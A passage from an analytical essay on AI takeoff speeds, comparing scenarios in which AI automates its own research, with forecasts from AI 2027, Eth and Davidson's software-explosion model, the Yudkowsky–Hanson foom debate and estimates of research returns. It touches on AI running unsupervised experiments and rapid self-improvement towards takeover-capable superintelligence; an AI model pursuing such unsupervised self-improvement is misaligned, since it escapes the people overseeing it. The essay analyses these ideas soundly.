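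Both sceptics expect ideas to get harder to find. Lambert cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake" and a study in which patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents per person are weak evidence, given how much technology has advanced since then. Smith summarises more relevant work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose figures show that AI progress has accelerated but each further gain has cost more in research spending.

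The usual reply is that AI can also multiply the number of researchers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about 15 months. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that feedback could outrun diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. But more researchers won't help much if they all have to wait for the same chips.

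Lambert's last argument is that people decide which projects get computing power, and they are unlikely to let AI spend billions of dollars on experiments without supervision. He does not think this would slow progress much on its own. Competition could weaken this constraint further, since companies would be under pressure to give AI more freedom if their rivals did.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the most optimistic answer to the sceptics. Smith quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could practise on problems whose answers are easy to check. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, although he agrees that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. The comparison with mathematics is strongest for tasks such as making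 code run faster. Choosing a research programme is harder to practise because the results may take months.

Naam tentatively estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A self-sustaining loop would keep speeding up progress without more labour or computing power from outside. AI companies keep adding both, however, so a weaker loop can still make growth faster. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), likewise finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent models imply, but that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching that extreme. Lambert and Naam therefore make a better case against an explosion than against faster growth.

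### Anthropic's three futures

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three futures that overlap with the six scenarios. In one, the trend stalls. This could happen if more computing power and data don't produce research judgement, or if chips and electricity run short. If a new idea later restarts progress, the stall is the flat stretch in Scenario 4. Otherwise this future falls outside the list, because all six scenarios end in superintelligence. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, since every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve without flattening. The curve may even have steepened, as Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can finish reliably now doubles about every four months, down from every seven.

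Anthropic thinks its evidence points to another future, in which AI does most of the development work while people choose directions and judge results. This is closest to Scenario 2. But Anthropic expects efficiency gains to compound, so growth would stay smooth only if another part of development slowed down. Human code review is already a bottleneck at the company, and its staff have more ideas than they can pursue.

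In the remaining future, AI designs its own successors, and progress depends only on computing power and on how fast AI finds more efficient methods. Full automation alone doesn't determine the shape of the curve, so this future need not be Scenario 3. If computing power grows steadily and better methods get harder to find, the result could be Scenario 4 with no human researchers. If each improvement makes the next one easier, the curve bends upward. Anthropic does not choose between these possibilities, and its timeline dates the step only as "20XX?"

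## The case that self-improvement bends the curve

People who expect Scenario 3, in which self-improvement suddenly bends the curve upwards, mostly accept that progress has been smooth so far. One participant in the LessWrong discussion found the smoothness mildly surprising but irrelevant, because people who predicted rapid change had always expected it to begin once AI could do AI research.

### How the loop would run

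To do more research, AI companies have mostly had to hire more people, and good researchers are scarce. Once AI can do a research task, the amount of that work a company can do depends on how many copies of the AI it can run and how good each copy is.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the company can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the figure to reach many millions within a few years. At the time, perhaps a few hundred thousand people worldwide worked on AI software, and most of them were not trying to advance the best models.

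Each copy may do less work than a human researcher, though. The first AI able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

But those copies would be working on AI software, and better software makes them more efficient and more capable. If they find a way to halve the computation each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many. If they find a better training method, each copy of the next model does better work. Eth and Davidson consider the gains in capability much more important than the gains in efficiency. Either way, the next round of research begins with a stronger workforce, without new hires or chip factories.

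### Why the last human tasks matter

This loop is weak while people still do part of the work. Amdahl's law, which Lambert uses to argue against runaway progress, also explains why the change could be sudden. The table shows how much faster research runs overall when AI speeds up part of it and people do the rest at their old pace.

| Share of the work AI does | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is 1,000 times faster |
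|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 95 percent | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100 percent | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If AI works 100 times faster than human researchers and takes over another tenth of their work each year, research reaches about twice its original pace after five years and about nine times after nine. In the tenth year it goes from nine times to 100 times, so almost all of the acceleration comes in the last year, even though automation advances at a steady rate.

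Another participant in the discussion found it hard to imagine a magical threshold between automating 99.99 percent of the work and automating all of it. The table partly supports this doubt. If AI is ten times faster than people, automating the last 1 percent makes almost no difference. If AI is a thousand times faster, automating the last 1 percent makes research eleven times faster. A sharp bend therefore requires AI to be far faster than people at the work it already does, and the remaining human work to be slowing the research down.

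Two things would make the bend less sharp in practice. Researchers can focus on the tasks AI can't yet do, so each remaining task gets more attention as fewer are left. Some of the delay also has nothing to do with people, since an experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week would still take a week with no human researchers involved.

### A software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson ask whether progress would keep accelerating if AI could do all AI research but the amount of hardware stopped growing. They call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion. They hold hardware fixed to find out whether software improvements alone are enough. They do not expect hardware to stop growing, and they think its growth would make an explosion more likely.

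Their toy model begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Each further doubling needs more papers than the last, because the easy discoveries come first. In one version, the number of papers needed triples each time, and in the other it grows by 50%. The table extends both versions one step beyond the original example.

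| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if the number triples | Months taken | Papers needed if the number grows by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both versions, but in the first its difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. In the second, the workforce grows faster, and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling required exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential. Eth and Davidson measure this balance with *r*, the returns to research, and think an explosion with fixed hardware is fairly likely but far from certain.

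Taken literally, the second version reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Real software would run into physical limits first, but Eth and Davidson see little reason to expect those limits to be just above human level. Humans were merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Training the first AI able to do all AI research will also probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which leaves a lot of room for more efficient learning.

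Even a fizzle would start fast. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubled about every six months in 2025, and they suppose that the doubling time falls to one month when AI takes over all the research. If each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, software improves about 30-fold in 300 days. They very roughly compare this with the pace at which the best AI was already improving from software, hardware and spending combined. A fizzle could therefore look like Scenario 4, at least for the first year. If each doubling instead takes 63 percent as long as the last, the result is Scenario 3, with the same 30-fold gain taking about ten weeks and the next one about a week.

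Governments or companies might also prevent the bend by slowing AI research whenever it seemed too fast and speeding it up whenever it seemed too slow. Growth might then stay close to exponential even with a very powerful loop. Eth and Davidson compare this possibility with Covid, when governments imposed restrictions as cases rose and dropped them as cases fell.

### Why fixed hardware need not stop it

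The most serious objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Computing power grew quickly while algorithms were improving, so the extra chips may explain much of that improvement. A million AI researchers with the same chips as before might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If someone found a way to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, any researcher with one could run experiments on that scale. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing the research, given plenty of time, could check every experiment for bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on prompts and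 "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, which need much less computing power.

These savings would multiply. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an essay examining a well-known forecast of rapid takeoff, works out how they could produce a 2,500-fold speed-up. Researchers would have to choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half their experiments, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. The essay points out that any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. But a much smaller speed-up would still bend the curve. Doubling the value of each experiment and halving the computing power it needs would make research four times as productive on the same chips.

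Limited computing power may still cap the speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an economic model in which labour can only partly replace computing power. If computing power is fixed, adding researchers raises the pace of progress towards a maximum, which is about 32 times the starting pace in one example. Such a limit would rule out endless acceleration, but a 32-fold speed-up would be a clear break from the old trend.

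A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* doubted that the bottleneck is so strict. Over 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million, while the labour devoted to the most advanced AI had grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If computing power and labour are poor substitutes for each other, research that had a good balance of the two at the start should have been badly short of labour by the end, so more labour would help a great deal. This is a useful check on the model, but it gives little evidence about what happens after AI has multiplied the labour many times over.

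Eth and Davidson themselves raise a problem that is harder to answer, which is that past progress may make future research look easier than it will be. Each increase in hardware has let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, and the first of these may be easy to find. With fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale.

Training time also limits the pace of self-improvement. If every new model needs months of training, each round takes at least that long. But a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose training takes two months and new methods make it 30 times more efficient. The company could train its next model in a third of the time, about 20 days, and still have a tenfold gain left to make that model more powerful. If it does this repeatedly, each round is shorter than the last. Eth and Davidson therefore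 expect retraining to delay an explosion more than prevent it.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns this mechanism into a dated story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. It tracks how many times faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve than they would without AI's help. Everything in the table was a forecast when the story came out in April 2025.

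| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed-up in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solves well-specified coding problems very quickly | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Nearly matches the best experts at building and running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Codes better than any human | 4 times |
| August 2027 | Does most of the important research | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 times |

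The speed-up rises from 1.5 to 4 in about a year, then from 4 to 50 in six months. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed. Yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because people still have to choose the experiments and chips still have to run them. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate that if coding became about 100 times faster, research as a whole would become only about 5 times faster, slightly more than the fourfold speed-up in the story.

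Outsiders would notice even less. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so making algorithmic progress four times faster only about doubles the overall pace. The big jump comes later in 2027, when AI acquires "research taste", or judgement about what to study and which experiments to run. By September, 300,000 copies are thinking at about 50 times human speed, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the speed-up in algorithmic progress to about 50 times.

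Kokotajlo and Lifland date the later steps by estimating how long people alone would need for each one, with no growth in training compute, and then adjusting for AI's help. For example, they guess that people would take 95 years to get from an AI vastly better than the best AI researchers to full superintelligence. At 250 times the human pace, that work would take about four and a half months. Their median forecast is that superintelligence will arrive in April 2028, about a year after AI surpasses the best coders.

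These dates are very uncertain. The 80 percent range for those 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

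Their forecasts have since moved a long way in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, published its *AI Futures Model*. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier one had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 percent.

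Then the forecast dates began to move earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That update also changed the model to include the time needed to train new systems, which lowered the estimated probability of a very fast takeoff.

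In the latest and most dramatic revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. By this they roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

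Their main reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. That would put actual progress five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

The new date does not depend entirely on future acceleration. One of their simpler methods extends the recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration from automation, and still predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. When they fit their full model to the 1.7-fold speed-up alone, the median is February 2027. It moves later when they also assume that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May. The forecast is very sensitive to a few uncertain measurements. Eleven months earlier, the same group was moving its dates by years in the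 other direction.

### Two objections from experience

Research tools have improved many times before without causing an intelligence explosion. Compilers, which translate readable programs into instructions for a machine, saved programmers a huge amount of work, and a good compiler helps people write the next one. Anyone who argues that self-improvement will bend the curve has to explain why AI would be different.

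People who expect self-improvement to bend the curve reply that each earlier tool took over one step and left the rest to humans. A programmer with a compiler still had to decide what to write, so each compiler did little to speed up work on the next, and companies still had to hire more programmers to get much more done. AI that could do every step would remove that limit. The argument is sound, but it implies that history gives no reason to expect an explosion from partial automation, however impressive the tools are, and there is no past example of full automation to learn from.

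The other objection is that AI has been improving AI for years and the curve hasn't visibly bent. Eth and Davidson reported in 2025 that several AI researchers felt about twice as productive at programming with GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. By then, models were also producing training data for other models.

However, the theory predicts only a small effect at this stage. In *AI 2027*, algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as they would without AI's help. If algorithms account for half of progress, the overall pace rises by only 25 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. The objection's premise is also weaker than it was, since METR now thinks progress at Anthropic may have roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

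People who use this defence can explain away any result. If the curve doesn't bend next year, they can always point to some task that people still do. They therefore need to say in advance what would change their minds.

### What would count against a bend

The clearest evidence against this case would be if a company fully automated its AI research and then found that each doubling in software efficiency took longer than the last. This wouldn't take long to establish, since in Eth and Davidson's two examples the fifth doubling takes about 100 days if progress is slowing and less than 5 if it is accelerating. But outsiders would learn of the result only if companies measured their software progress and disclosed it, as Eth and Davidson recommend.

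Some evidence could come earlier. Naam cites OpenAI figures in which a huge increase in AI use brought a much smaller increase in experiments. This is already some evidence against a strong self-improvement loop, and it would be much stronger evidence if the gain stayed that small after AI had learned to choose experiments well. Historical research could also show whether breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, depended on rapidly growing hardware. If they did, software alone would seem less able to sustain an explosion.

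*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes how widely experts disagree about the loop and calls for direct tests. For example, a company could give one research team ten times as much AI labour but no more chips for experiments, and compare its results with those of a similar team. If the extra labour made little difference, a fixed supply of chips would be a much bigger obstacle than Eth and Davidson suppose.

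The mechanism could also be real without producing Scenario 3, if AI took over the remaining human tasks slowly enough to spread out the acceleration. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, that will count against the latest forecast from Lifland and colleagues, but much less against the idea that full automation would bend the curve.

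## Worlds with no smooth run-up

Scenarios 5 and 6 leave out the years of steady scaling that came before AI did much of its own research. The list labels each an "alt-world" without explaining why it is included, but both are relevant to whether the route matters. Scenario 5 is the takeoff people had in mind when they first argued about the subject, so it shows what "sharp" originally meant. Scenario 6 keeps today's growth rate and changes only its cause.

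### The older picture

The idea behind Scenario 5 goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky later quoted the passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which recasts it as a question about how fast an AI's intelligence grows when the AI uses it to improve itself.

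Good's argument begins with a machine that already outperforms everyone, so it leaves open how people build that machine. Decades of smooth scaling could come first. The argument also doesn't establish a speed, since the machine could take fifty years to design a better one.

Yudkowsky argued that the change would be abrupt. Human discoveries help people make further discoveries, but the brain that makes them has hardly changed in ten thousand years. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would be improving the source of its discoveries. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises a December 2008 post in which he argued that such a process should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a runaway rise. He thought progress at anything like the human pace was extremely unlikely. For example, if each improvement leads to another that is 20 percent smaller, the total gain levels off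 at five times the first improvement, but if each is 20 percent larger, the total grows without limit.

In the classic story, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes it in *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), a small team builds a system that needs very little computing power. The system improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, while the rest of the world carries on as usual.

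Hanson was Yudkowsky's main opponent. Dai and Crowley's article *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates their long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias to late 2008, with a live debate in 2011. Hanson and Yudkowsky published the exchange as a book of the same name in 2013. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invented and improved technologies over decades. Each invention gave others a place to start, as mechanical gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

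Hanson also saw intelligence differently, as an average of abilities across many tasks, so he expected machines to overtake people at one task after another. He rejected what he called a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that an ordinary person can usually beat, and within weeks that machine can take over the world. The biographical article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes his view that "this degree of unevenness seems implausibly extreme".

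### What large trained models did and did not refute

Scenario 5 was wrong about how powerful AI would begin. Large trained models improved in public for years, required huge amounts of computing power and became useful to millions of people long before they could do research alone. This looks much more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. Byrnes writes that most safety researchers now place the classic story somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

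But Hanson's many shared contributions don't explain the progress very well either. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took small models, removed important innovations from that period, and measured the loss. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. A summary of their work, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the improvement to innovations that help more as computing power grows. Byrnes counts only two of these, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

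It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky was right that self-improvement must either flatline or explode. The recent speed-up at Anthropic has done neither, but people are still heavily involved there. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that humans also set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for recent mathematical discoveries. Yudkowsky was writing about a process that improves itself with little human involvement, and nobody has yet tested one.

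### The same curve with a different cause

Yudkowsky's argument implies that Scenario 6, in which self-improvement settles at about today's pace, is very unlikely, because the gains from each round would have to stay in balance. Some outside limit, such as the supply of chips, might keep them balanced. The scenario is still a good test of the view that only the curve matters.

Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year in two worlds. In the scaling world, computing power grows fourfold and human researchers make algorithms three times more efficient. In the Scenario 6 world, computing power grows only 1.5-fold, and AI researchers make algorithms eight times more efficient. Without AI, human researchers there would make them only 1.2 times more efficient. These figures are only illustrative, but we can use them to compare what happens in each world when something goes wrong for a year.

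| Event | Growth in effective compute, scaling world | Growth in effective compute, Scenario 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 12 times | 12 times |
| The supply of chips stops growing | 3 times at most | Up to 8 times |
| Automated research stops | 12 times | 1.8 times |

An observer who had seen only the curve could not predict the last two rows. If they lived in Scenario 6 but assumed that scaling was responsible, they would expect a chip shortage to remove most of the growth, when it might remove very little. They would also expect a ban on automated research to make no difference, when it would almost stop progress. A government that relied on their advice would restrict chips instead of automated research.

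The figure of 3 for a chip shortage in the scaling world is probably too high. To show why, Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that transformers have some advantage over the older design in 2018, and that the advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 models. If developers switch in 2018 and then only add chips, they would measure an extra tenfold algorithmic improvement by 2025 using the usual method, even though nobody has changed the algorithm since the switch. If the supply of chips had stopped growing, this measured progress would have stopped too.

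Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have added up to less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. If those were the only gains to survive a chip shortage, effective compute in the scaling world would grow 1.3-fold that year instead of threefold. Better training data would add something. In Scenario 6, chip growth is too small to explain most of the algorithmic gains, but a shortage would still hurt somewhat because the AI researchers run on chips.

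Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if many algorithmic improvements help only at larger scale, attempts to limit algorithmic research without limiting computing power will probably be ineffective. This conclusion fits the scaling world but would be badly wrong in Scenario 6.

So the view that only the curve matters holds until somebody intervenes or an input runs short. The real world has also moved some way from the first column of the table towards the second. Halting automated research would barely have slowed Anthropic in 2022, but doing so now would undo whatever speed-up AI has brought since then.

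### A new paradigm that owes little to today's models

Scenario 5 is now ruled out, but something very like it could still happen in another branch of AI. Language models might keep improving for ten years while a few researchers work on an unrelated kind of system that does nothing useful. That system could then become superintelligent within months, with no smooth run-up of its own.

Byrnes expects roughly this, and his main evidence is the human brain. He regards the cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure, as more or less a single learning algorithm. The design fits in a small genome and took little evolution after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same basic brain invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple "core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it. He thinks language models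 lack it and that companies compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

Byrnes's most unusual claim is that once a system built on the discovery can do anything that language models can't, superintelligence would take little more research. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but imitation makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work its way up from nothing, as AlphaZero did at Go, so he expects most of the work to come before it surpasses language models at anything. He guesses that the rest would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Thirty people could do that in a year, whereas by his account *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

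He also guesses that someone could train such a system on about one gaming graphics card, in perhaps a couple of weeks. Going from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to try. Byrnes doubts that anyone would put the system to work before it became superintelligent, so the economy would not go through the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

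Self-improvement has only a small part in this. Byrnes uses a formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving the system

In the usual case for Scenario 3, improvement is difficult and getting harder, but AI increases the effort even faster. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy once researchers have the right algorithm, so the effort need not increase at all. By the time AI could do excellent research, most of the takeoff would be over, and self-improvement would only shorten the rest. His scenario has the same shape as Scenario 5 but a different cause.

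An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. In 2025 Byrnes answered that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, 167 years after it was proposed. His comparison still holds, because finding the proof did take a very long search. But the proof is awkward for his view that language models will remain research tools, like search engines or code libraries. If they can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, they might also help to find a new paradigm, and the discovery would then result from the smooth progress before it. Byrnes has since compared language models to chess engines, which get stronger every year without getting any closer to taking over the world. He also says he hardly cares who finds the new paradigm, because he is worried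 about what follows.

The best reply comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*. He argues that any new paradigm will have a weaker version first, without assuming that language models will lead to superintelligence. Before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will probably be able to train a less efficient system on a huge cluster, and that system will already automate large parts of AI research. He expects the gap between the two to be more than a year. If the early version needs 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain, removing that inefficiency will take time. Developers could also combine it with language models, which would smooth the transition further. Greenblatt estimates that takeoff will last six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

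A simple idea also doesn't guarantee quick results. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to today's models took years. Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small steps, so each innovation in the brain was probably useful when it appeared. If there are 20 of them, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre general AI and need years to find the rest. Someone else objected that engineers may not find the innovations in the order evolution did. A person who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

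Byrnes accepts there will be weaker versions but expects them to be worse than language models, so nobody will pay them much attention. He also thinks the history of language models supports him. If the core algorithm has improved by less than a factor of ten since 2018, perhaps researchers get close to the best version of a new method quickly and would soon remove Greenblatt's factor of 1,000. Byrnes admits that this is weak evidence and that he has never trained a language model.

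Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, expects a new paradigm to cause much less disruption. He thinks companies will look for one only when language models stop improving, and that progress will then continue from the same point at the same rate. He estimates its arrival with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that says the wait for the next event will be about as long as the time since the last. In its simplest form, if the last breakthrough came *a* years ago,

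chance of another within *t* years = t / (t + a)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important idea within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. Byrnes himself guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away.

Alexander's argument for continuity has a weakness. He says that scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that the next paradigm could skip this step because the data centres already exist. But if a company can give a promising method 1,000 times more computing power within weeks, the method's capability could jump.

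Greenblatt's case against a takeoff in days is stronger than Byrnes's case for one, which requires several uncertain guesses to be right at once. A takeoff over several months is harder to dismiss, particularly because so much hardware is already in place. If a system built on a new paradigm first outperforms language models while running on an enormous cluster, people will have some warning, as Greenblatt expects. If Byrnes is right, they will see only unimpressive toy models until shortly before superintelligence arrives, which is also what they would see if no such paradigm existed.

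## What decides whether feedback accelerates progress

Each time AI researchers improve their own software, the same chips can do more research, but the next improvement is harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, progress speeds up without any new chips or people, which leads to Scenario 3. If the second is stronger, progress slows unless something from outside keeps it going, which leaves Scenarios 2 and 4. Economists had an equation for this balance long before anyone applied it to AI.

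### From Jones's equation to a threshold

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research improves technology. In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is the rate of progress, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the rate of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1, and four times as many if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, then once software is twice as good, it takes twice as many researchers to keep improving it by the same percentage each year.

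While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI can do all of it, L depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run. If the amount of computing power, C, stays fixed, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Since δ and C don't change, the outcome depends on the exponent of A:

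p = 1 + λ − β

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, p is above 1 and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

Eth and Davidson's returns to research, r, express the same condition as a ratio:

r = λ / β

The quantity r is the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so r is above 1 exactly when p is. The two usually have different values except at 1. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the exponent called p here.

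Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| β | p | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 7.1 months | 2.4 years | 12.3 years |

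With β at 0.8, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling, or just under four years. With β at 1.25, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

The three cases look similar at first. An r of 1.25 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but for a year or two the curve would be hard to distinguish from Scenario 2. The sudden change in Scenario 3 requires either a larger r or a big jump in the amount of research when AI takes over. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, where each doubling took three-quarters as long as the last, r was about 1.7.

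The value of r also doesn't determine the speed. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is still 1.25, but p is only 1.1. Each doubling then takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes 15 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 7.7 times as long.

An r below 1 doesn't guarantee Scenario 4 either, because the supply of chips will probably keep growing. Suppose AI does all the research and the computing power that runs it grows fourfold a year. If r is below 1, the same equation implies that software efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate, equal to r / (1 − r) times the growth rate of computing power, with both rates measured in logarithms. An r of about 0.44 would continue today's threefold yearly improvement in software, and an r of 0.5 would make it fourfold. An r of 0.8 would make it 256-fold, much faster than today even though the loop can't sustain acceleration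 by itself. Scenario 4 therefore requires either an r well below the usual threshold of 1 or some other obstacle, such as a shortage of chips.

### What past progress implies about r

AI research has never been fully automated, so estimates of r come from years when people did most of the work. When efficiency and research labour both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an r of 1.07.

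Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who wrote *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
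| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | None | 1 to 4 |

Most central estimates are above 1, which favours Scenario 3, but four of the six ranges include values on both sides of the threshold.

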